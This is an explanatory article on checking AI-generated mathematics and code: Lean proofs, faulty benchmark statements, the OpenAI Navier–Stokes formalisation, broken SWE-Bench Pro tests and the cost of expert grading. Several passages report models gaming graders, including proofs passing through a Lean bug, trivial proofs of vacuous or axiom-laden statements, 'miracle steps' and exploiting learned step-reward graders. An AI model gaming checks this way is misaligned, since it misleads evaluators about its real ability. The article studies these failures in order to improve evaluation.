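Human readers are slow, and a wrong answer presented as correct can mislead language-model graders. A formal proof can be checked without either, because the claim and every step are written in a language strict enough for an ordinary program to verify. One such language is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the computer science blog Computational Complexity. Mathematicians have since adopted Lean, and AI systems can now write it for them.

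### A proof in Lean

The calculation for the falling stone could look like this in Lean:

```
import Mathlib

theorem stone (t : ℝ) (ht : 0 ≤ t)
    (fall : 20 = 10 * t^2 / 2) : t = 2 := by
  have square : t^2 = 4 := by linarith
  nlinarith
```

- The first line loads Mathlib, a large library of definitions and proved theorems.
- The next two lines state the theorem. The time t is a real number, it isn't negative, and it satisfies h = gt²/2 with the numbers filled in. The claim is t = 2, and the word "by" starts the proof.
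- The line beginning with "have" proves an intermediate step, t² = 4. It uses linarith, a small search program that looks for a proof by simple arithmetic.
- The last line finishes the proof with nlinarith, which can also multiply known facts together. It needs the condition ht, because otherwise t could be −2.

Mistakes in the search programs do no harm, because each program has to produce a detailed proof, which Lean's kernel, a small trusted program, checks against the rules of logic. If any step fails, Lean rejects the whole proof. A human marker might forgive a solver who forgot to rule out −2, but Lean would reject the proof. It would also reject t = h/g as a general formula, because the formula doesn't follow from the law of motion.

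This protection depends on the surrounding software sending the proof to the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in versions of Lean before 4.20.0 that could drop a theorem without reporting an error. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean, had passed because of this bug. A grader should therefore use a repaired version and list the axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof) that each proof relies on.

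### Checking that the statement is the right one

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. A person has to do that by reading the statement and every definition it uses. This takes less than a minute for the stone example, but the reader also has to know Lean's conventions. Lean defines division by zero as 0, so √(2h/g) equals 0 when g is 0, which would mean a stone lands immediately if there were no gravity.

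Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for faulty statements in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Their programs searched for warning signs, such as a division with nothing to rule out a zero divisor. They also tried to prove that a statement was false or that its conditions contradicted each other. Across 13 versions of the benchmarks, containing 10,318 problems, the programs reported 4,833 findings. Of these, 398 came with a mechanical proof of the fault.

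Neither figure is an error rate. The same fault can count several times because the versions overlap, and many of the warnings were harmless. A language model that reviewed the warnings for one benchmark, ProverBench, dismissed 35% of them. ProverBench also accounts for half of the 398 proven faults, because it declared 199 facts as axioms, so a model could "prove" each one by citing it.

A statement is vacuous if its conditions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. CombiBench, another of the five, included an olympiad problem about an endlessly repeating word whose shortest period is N letters. To express "shortest", the Lean version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and it counts as a period because shifting a word by 0 letters leaves it unchanged. No word could meet the conditions, so a model could prove the theorem in a few lines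 without doing any combinatorics.

Another CombiBench statement was unprovable. The problem is to prove that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The Lean version didn't require the 997 points to be different. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the statement was false. CombiBench has since corrected both problems.

These faults affect scores much as a bad answer key does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues repaired 20 unprovable statements and tested two models on them. Neither model had solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the repaired versions and the other solved two. Statements that are weaker than intended raise scores instead. An AI system called Aristotle found a trivial proof of Problem 124 from a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only because the formal version was easier than the problem Erdős had meant. Nobody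 had noticed the difference before the system found the proof.

Language models can look for errors in meaning, which simple checking programs miss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reviewed 92 problems for six kinds of error for $13.71, or about 15 cents per problem. It found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of its objections were right, so someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics still has to review them. Missing conditions are a good first thing to check. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), experts classified 31 problematic statements written by models and found that 25 lacked a necessary condition and five were false as stated.

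### The Navier–Stokes proofs

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The company's agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it.

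Anyone can run the Lean check without having to trust OpenAI, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out. To accept the result, a mathematician has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but not the 166-page paper. Expert refereeing took about 12 hours per solution in First Proof, where no solution was longer than 12 pages.

Writing a formal proof used to take far more work than refereeing an ordinary one. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, quotes a 2005 estimate of 40 hours to formalize one page of an undergraduate textbook. At that rate, 166 pages would take 6,640 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Cook guesses that a research page takes 20 times as long, which brings the total to 132,800 hours. Comparing that total with OpenAI's 17 hours overstates the saving, because the 17 hours are elapsed time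 on an unstated number of computers. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes work used millions of dollars of computing, but gives no separate price for the Lean step.

The formal statement of a famous problem needs public scrutiny, and that of the Navier–Stokes problem got some before anyone had a proof. The Lean developer Kim Morrison pointed out a fault in an earlier Lean version during an online discussion (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025). The collection that contained that version, described in Reservoir's *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, now includes small proofs that show why certain wordings are wrong, and Lean checks these proofs whenever someone rebuilds the collection.

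Formal proofs are also affecting when mathematicians publish. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were working on related equations, released three results in September but held back a fourth because Lean hadn't finished verifying it. On 20 November they posted a 79-page proof that a fluid can break down with no outside force (Faisal, 2026, *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof*).

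### When the translation differs from the original

A Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, but the written proof that came with it may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code and found that they don't match. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and a different argument in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code therefore can't be used to verify the paper, but they don't say that the paper is wrong.

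They also show how translating a proof into Lean can hide a plain mistake. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors and returned a valid proof. A grader that accepted the written argument because its translation passed would have accepted a flawed proof.

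Faithful translation into Lean matters a great deal when grading written reasoning. The simplest way to avoid translation is to have the model under test submit its proof in Lean. Otherwise, someone has to compare the written proof with its translation step by step. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because ordinary language can be ambiguous in unlimited ways. Their result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often translation fails on typical proofs.

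Translation errors also affect short answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that turns a model's answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it. Its precision was 84.5%, so 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

### Checking an example or an answer directly

Some claims can be checked without a formal proof. If a question asks for a prime number above 10, a program can test whether the submitted number is prime, so it accepts 13 even if the expert wrote 11. The faulty Omni-MATH key that listed only four pairs of integers would also have been caught by substituting GPT-5's extra pairs into the problem, which shows that they work.

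Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, built 4,707 counterexample tasks, each by removing one condition from a true theorem. For example, if ab = ac and a isn't 0, then b = c. Without the condition on a, a model can refute the claim with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2. Each task has its own small program, which checks that the remaining conditions hold and the conclusion fails for the model's answer. On the test tasks, a check typically took 132 milliseconds.

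One of the researchers then checked by hand 177 decisions made by the programs, which a language model had written, and agreed with 99 of 101 acceptances and 74 of 76 rejections. The method works only for claims that a single example can settle. If a model fails to find a counterexample, the claim may still be false.

Another quick check is to substitute the answer into the original problem. Unlike comparing two formulas symbolically, this doesn't require a reference answer. For the stone, 2 s gives 10 × 2²/2 = 20 metres, as required, while 4 s gives 80 metres, so a question writer who got 4 s by forgetting the square root would have caught the mistake.

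Substituting an answer back into the equation can't show that the answer is complete. If the question asks for every solution of x² = 4, the answer "2" passes although −2 is missing. Substitution also doesn't check the reasoning.

### Tests as an answer key for code

When the answer is code, the tests it must pass serve as the answer key, and they can be wrong in similar ways.

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. A model has to add a feature or fix a fault, and its code must pass hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for the older benchmark. By July, OpenAI had withdrawn that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

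An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each suspicious task, and 249 were judged broken, or 34.1%. Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so both may have missed some broken tasks.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main types, each of which has a counterpart in an ordinary answer key:

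| Fault in the task | Effect | Similar fault in a short-answer question |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details that the task never mentioned | Rejects working code | The key accepts only one wording |
| The task leaves out a requirement that the tests enforce | Rejects reasonable code | The stone question omits the value of g |
| Tests cover too little of the feature | Accepts incomplete code | The tolerance is too wide |
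| The task points to the wrong behaviour | Rejects code that follows the instructions | The question contradicts the key |

The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks. In some of those, incomplete code may have passed because the tests were weak. In others, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the original code in training.

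An independent audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names that the tasks didn't give. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure, which also counts tasks that are too easy to pass.

Adding tests helps only if the new tests are good. Gupta and Joshi report that pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 28.9% when its tests were expanded 80-fold. In another study they cite, language models wrote extra tests to repair weak ones, but 61.9% of the new tests were defective because they rejected the reference solution.

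### Which subjects this reaches

Formal checking works best where people can fully define a correct result. That covers much of mathematics and some practical problems. Cook suggests proving that a set of security policies is consistent, or that an automated contract never exceeds a maximum liability.

Even within mathematics and computer science, some fields are much harder to formalise than others. The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the human-written one. According to Computational Complexity, it is probably very large in theoretical computer science, and a reader replied with three examples where it was around 1,000. AI can do much of the work of formalising proofs, so this obstacle may shrink.

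Physical modelling has a different obstacle, which is that Lean can't check whether the model fits the real world. The stone proof assumes the law of motion. Lean confirms that t = 2 follows from that law, but can't confirm that air resistance is small enough to ignore. The Navier–Stokes result has the same limit. It proves that the equations allow infinite speeds. No real fluid can move infinitely fast, so OpenAI describes this as a breakdown in how the equations model the fluid.

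A program can check the arithmetic of a drug dose, but whether the drug suits a patient depends on clinical trials and the patient's condition. Legal questions often depend on words such as "reasonable", which courts interpret case by case and which have no definition a program could apply. Gupta and Joshi find that developers who train models with automatic rewards rely on rubrics and language-model judges for medicine, science and open-ended writing. These judges can grade a response wrongly, and the rubric may contain the wrong criteria.

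## Deciding whether to grade answers, reasoning or both

When no program can check the reasoning, a tester has to decide how much of it is worth paying someone to read. The decision depends on how much each response costs to grade, how many questions the budget then covers, how well graders agree, and how well the score measures the ability being tested.

The table shows what $1,000 buys if an expert charges $60 an hour. The reading times come from QEDBench and First Proof. The model prices are GPT-4o's price for comparing answers and Grayzel's price for grading olympiad proofs.

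| Method | Cost per response | Responses for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A program compares answers | Almost nothing | No practical limit |
| A language model compares answers | $0.002 | 500,000 |
| A language model grades a proof | $0.0016–0.16 | 6,000–600,000 |
| Experts grade a university-level proof | $45 | 22 |
| Experts referee a research proof | $720 | 1 |

Grading only a few responses gives an imprecise score. If a model gets about 70% right, a score from 1,000 questions has a 95% margin of error of ±2.8 points. A score from 22 questions has a margin of about ±19 points, which is too wide to distinguish most models. Only 16% of the 445 benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

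Graders also agree less when they have more to judge. Yeadon and colleagues' labellers agreed less when they moved from grading answers to grading reasoning. In *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians score research-level proofs from 0 to 3. When different people graded the same proof, they gave the same score 56.2% of the time and came within one point 89.6% of the time.

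Language models can grade easier proofs about as consistently as human judges. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, for at most 40 cents each, while two human judges agreed with each other on 90.4%. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that most models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. OpenAI's o3 judged only 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, so a tester should use a different model for grading than the one being tested.

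What a score shows about an ability is harder to quantify. *Measuring what Matters* uses "construct validity" to mean how well a score supports a claim about an ability. Only 53.4% of the papers it reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity. A test that grades only answers may be good evidence that a model can get the right result, but much weaker evidence that it can derive that result.

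### The case for grading only answers

Comparing a large set of answers with an answer key gives a precise score that anyone can reproduce. The grader can't be swayed by fluent prose and has no reason to mark down an unfamiliar method. If the answer is hard to guess, getting it right is also good evidence of sound reasoning.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) supports that last point. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check models' solutions to MATH-500 problems against correct solutions. Right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare for every model tested, which the researchers attribute to the large number of possible answers. When models only had to say which of two responses was better, the three reported rates of right choices with flawed explanations ranged from 26% to 44%.

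Adding a poor reasoning grader could make such a test worse. A grader with GPT-5.2 Pro's error rates on university proofs would roughly halve the measured difference between two models. A tester comparing models may therefore learn more from accurately graded answers than from unreliable grades for reasoning.

### The case for grading reasoning

Some tasks have no short answer to compare, and for those that do, grading only the answer can miss large differences between models. Dekoninck and colleagues checked the proofs behind correct answers to contest problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar answer scores, but when a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of its score and o3 lost almost 30%.

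*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger drop. Grok 3 mini got 71.5% of the final answers right and o1 got 62.5%. When every step also had to be sound, Grok 3 mini scored 6.0% and o1 scored 8.0%. Grok 3 mini's nine-point lead disappeared, though o1's two-point lead may be chance. These are old models, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about current ones.

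A large range of possible answers doesn't always prevent shortcuts. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model with 4 billion parameters answer contest problems without writing any reasoning. Depending on the test, the correct answer was among the model's 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of the problems. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the correct answer 6.4% of the time.

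Mang and colleagues use "miracle step" to mean a jump to a correct result that the preceding steps don't justify. The correct answer was among the model's top 64 for 83% of the problems where its solutions contained miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems where they had other kinds of flaw. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers, though they can't rule out other shortcuts. Sixty-four tries is generous, since a test normally counts one answer, but the result does suggest that a question needs to be new as well as hard to guess.

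### The same choice in school examinations

Examiners weighed the same costs long before language models existed. American high-school students can earn college credit through Advanced Placement exams. According to Undark's *advanced placement exams grading system gets low marks* (2021), machines score the multiple-choice sections, while thousands of teachers gather for two week-long sessions to read the written answers. The *ASAP Pricing Study* (2014) found that human scoring of essays can account for more than 60% of an assessment's total cost.

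Test designers also care about reliability, a measure from 0 to 1 of how consistent scores are. A longer test is more reliable because chance differences between questions and between markers average out. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Suppose an hour of essays has a reliability of 0.60 and an hour of multiple choice has 0.90. Students would have to write, and markers grade, six hours of essays to match the multiple-choice section, since 6 × 0.60/(1 + 5 × 0.60) = 0.90.

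The written sections may not add much for that money. *On the Relative Value of Multiple-Choice, Constructed Response, and Examinee-Selected Items* (Lukhele, Thissen and Wainer, 1993) analysed AP exams in chemistry and US history and found that the written answers provided little information beyond what the multiple-choice answers gave. *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) found that the two sections mostly measured the same proficiency in computer science and chemistry.

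*Combining Multiple-Choice and Constructed Response Test Scores* (Wainer and Thissen, 1992) examines how to combine sections that need different kinds of scoring. The weights matter because a noisy section can make the total less accurate. Suppose a short-answer section and an essay section measure the same ability, with independent errors that have variances of 1 and 4. A plain average has an error variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, so it is less accurate than the short answers alone. With weights of 0.8 for short answers and 0.2 for essays, the variance falls to 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8. The same arithmetic applies to a benchmark that averages an answer score with a reasoning score.

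The AP findings depend on the fact that students who do well on one section tend to do well on the other. The same isn't always true of language models, as the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 show. A tester therefore has to read some solutions to find out whether reasoning scores would add much.

School testing also suggests how to keep that affordable. FairTest's *Costs, Values and Uses of Performance Assessment* summarises a proposal to give costly practical tasks to only a sample of students. The results would be too limited to grade each student, but good enough to assess a school. The same approach suits a benchmark, because its purpose is to assess the model rather than each response.

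### Reading a sample of the right answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 different questions and an automatic grader finds 70% of the answers right. Experts then read 100 of the 700 right answers, chosen at random, and find faulty reasoning in 16. This is also the rate that Yeadon and colleagues found on hard physics questions. The share of all responses that are both right and sound is about

0.70 × 0.84 = 0.588, or 58.8%

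Both factors are estimates, so the variance has two parts:

0.84² × (0.70 × 0.30)/1,000 + 0.70² × (0.84 × 0.16)/100 = 0.000148 + 0.000659 = 0.000807

The 95% margin is 1.96 × √0.000807 = 0.056, or 5.6 points, which gives an interval of 53.2% to 64.4%. More than 80% of the variance comes from the small number of readings, so adding readings would narrow the interval much more than adding questions.

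The next table assumes $45 per reading and $2 to grade all 1,000 answers automatically.

| What the experts read | Cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 responses chosen from all 1,000, with no automatic grading | $4,500 | ±9.6 points |
| 100 of the right answers | $4,502 | ±5.6 |
| 200 of the right answers | $9,002 | ±4.3 |
| All 700 right answers | $31,502 | ±3.1 |
| All 1,000 responses | $45,000 | ±3.1 |

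The two-stage design requires a tenth as much expert reading as checking every answer. It also gives a better estimate than 100 readings without automatic grading, because the experts don't spend time on answers already known to be wrong. Reading the 300 rejected answers would show where the model went wrong but wouldn't change the estimate, provided the grader and the key are accurate. If either might be inaccurate, the experts should also check some rejected answers and correct the score for the grader's errors.

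The estimate depends heavily on what the experts count as faulty. If they counted only errors in steps the answer depends on, which Yeadon and colleagues found in about 1% of right answers, the estimate would be about 69%, and reading the reasoning would hardly have changed the score. The tester should decide what counts as faulty before anyone starts reading.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how much expert reading to buy when a cheap grader scores everything. If experts read responses of every kind at the same rate, the best share to read is

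√[(cheap cost/expert cost) × D/(V − D)]

Here D is the average squared difference between the cheap and expert grades, and V is the variance of the expert grades. In the example, the automatic grader passes 112 unsound responses per 1,000, so D is 0.112, and V is 0.588 × 0.412 = 0.242. If running and grading one more question costs 50 cents and an expert reading costs $45, experts should read about 10% of the responses, or about 31% if the extra question costs $5. When the cheap grader is too inaccurate, experts should read every response.

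### Designs in between

Experts learn more from the same number of readings if they concentrate on doubtful cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend that the chance of an expert reading a response be proportional to the square root of the cheap grader's expected squared error. If the grader is wrong four times as often on one type of response, experts should read that type twice as often. Because the resulting sample is uneven, the readings need to be weighted to keep the estimate unbiased.

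Disagreement between model graders is one practical sign of doubt. Suppose they disagree about the reasoning in 200 of the 700 right answers, and that the reasoning is faulty in 40% of those and 6.4% of the other 500. The overall rate of faulty reasoning is still 16%. Reading 44 of the disputed answers and 56 of the others reduces the margin of error from ±5.6 to ±5.0 points, which would otherwise take about 130 readings. The saving is modest, and a tester doesn't know the error rates in advance. The experts also have to read some undisputed answers, since the graders may all miss the same faults.

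Another option is to ask for several results that a program can check. Schmitt and colleagues pair 77 research-level proof problems with 129 subquestions that can be checked this way. In one problem, the model has to find a formula for N(g), the number of graphs of a certain kind, for every whole number g ≥ 2. The subquestions ask for N(3), N(8) and N(10000). A model might find N(3) by listing the graphs, but that wouldn't work for N(10000), which requires something close to the general formula.

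Even then, a model could fit a formula to small cases without proving it. GPT-5.4 scored 75% on the subquestions, while mathematicians judged about 49% of its main solutions complete. The two percentages don't cover exactly the same problems, but Schmitt and colleagues could also use the human grades to see what the subquestions missed. Asking for more results also requires more reference answers. If each of four reference answers has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 8% of questions will have at least one wrong reference answer.

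A question writer can also make the final answer harder to reach without sound reasoning. For example, the question could ask how long the stone takes to fall from 20 metres and from 45 metres, because a wrong formula rarely fits two well-chosen cases. Such changes take little work compared with reading the reasoning, but they can't help if the task is to prove a given statement.

Experts can also grade only the results that people are most likely to rely on. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) uses an automatic grader for most of its olympiad results. Medallists, contest problem writers and mathematicians graded one full run for each of two models. This approach is sensible for comparing many versions of a system during development, but one run per model can't show how much the human grades would vary between runs.

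### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

In training, an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward adds up scores for individual steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that outcome rewards take few resources and are easy to apply on a large scale, but are sparse. If a 20-step solution fails, the reward doesn't show which step was wrong. Process rewards give more detailed feedback but are harder to collect and easier for the model to exploit.

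In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared rewarding answers with rewarding reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems and a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Their step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution. They also tried mixtures of the two rewards. For three of the rewards, they checked whether the model's reasoning on 45 questions was logically valid.

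| Reward | Right answers (1,319 questions) | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half and half | 57.4% | – |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | – |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Rewarding steps raised the share of right answers by 10 points. Palandye and colleagues' figures show valid reasoning less often with step rewards than with answer rewards, although they credit step rewards with improving reasoning. That difference, 22% versus 40%, could be chance, since there were only 45 questions. The model rewarded only for steps wrote long solutions that sometimes repeated or contradicted themselves, probably because every matching calculation earned credit, even if it wasn't part of a coherent argument. Mixing the rewards wasn't reliably better, because the mixture with 10% steps did worse than answers alone.

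A learned step grader carries more risk. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a small model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2% after researchers trained it against such a grader. In another, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the responses, so the grader had partly been rewarding the wording.

Mang and colleagues had more success by grading the whole argument. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each of about 9,000 problems, and a small model trained on Gemini's scores used the rubrics to score solutions from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B with these scores as rewards and another with rewards only for correct final answers. In 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the copy trained with rubric scores produced at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on 62.6% of the problems, compared with 26.7%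 for the other copy.

Across four tests, the number of solutions with miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because longer solutions contain more places to make a mistake. The rubrics seem to have mattered, because in a separate test of finding right answers with flawed reasoning, the rubric grader had an F1 score of 0.69, compared with 0.55 for a model with general instructions and 0.38 for an existing step grader.

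Gemini also judged whether the final solutions were sound, so the trained model may have learned to produce solutions that Gemini rates highly. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model. However, they didn't test Gemini grading directly without rubrics, so part of the gain may come from a strong teacher model rather than the rubrics.

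Rewarding correct answers is a sensible base where the answer key is reliable, and grading the whole argument against a rubric seems a better addition than crediting each step. The evidence doesn't show that rewarding steps is generally better. Qu and colleagues also rewarded whole proofs, and their model improved on short-answer questions too. With either kind of reward, experts still need to read new samples throughout training.

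### Matching the method to the purpose

How much of the reasoning to check depends on the consequences of a grading mistake. A ranking of models can be reliable despite many wrong grades if the errors affect all models about equally. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Gemini Deep Think saw only a problem and a proof, and put the proof in the correct one of four grade bands 50.2% of the time. Automatic grading with reference solutions and marking guidelines still ranked models reliably when scores were averaged over many proofs.

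When two models' answer scores are close, reading 100 right answers from each would reveal a difference in reasoning as large as the one between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A sample that size couldn't reliably distinguish a model with faulty reasoning in 16% of its right answers from one with 8%.

A claim about a capability needs an absolute figure, and the data support the claim only up to the lower end of the interval. In the two-stage example, the lower end is 53.2%, which supports the claim that the model gives correct solutions with sound reasoning to more than half of such questions, but not the claim that it does so for 60%.

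Averages are of little use for judging a single research result. Even if 84% of a model's correct answers are backed by sound reasoning, nobody should accept a particular theorem on that basis. Someone has to check the argument for that theorem, or a program has to check a formal proof of it.

| Purpose | What to grade | Who or what grades it | What to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Final answers to many new questions | A program, with a language model for comparisons it can't settle | Expert readings of equal random samples from the leading models |
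| Training | Final answers, and the whole argument where a good rubric exists | A program for answers, a language model for arguments | New expert readings as training proceeds |
| Certifying a capability | All final answers, and the reasoning behind a random sample of the right ones | A program or language model, then experts | A definition of faulty reasoning fixed in advance, and an interval around the result |
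| Accepting a research result | Every step of the argument | At least two specialists, or a proof checker such as Lean | A specialist's check of the citations or the formal statement |
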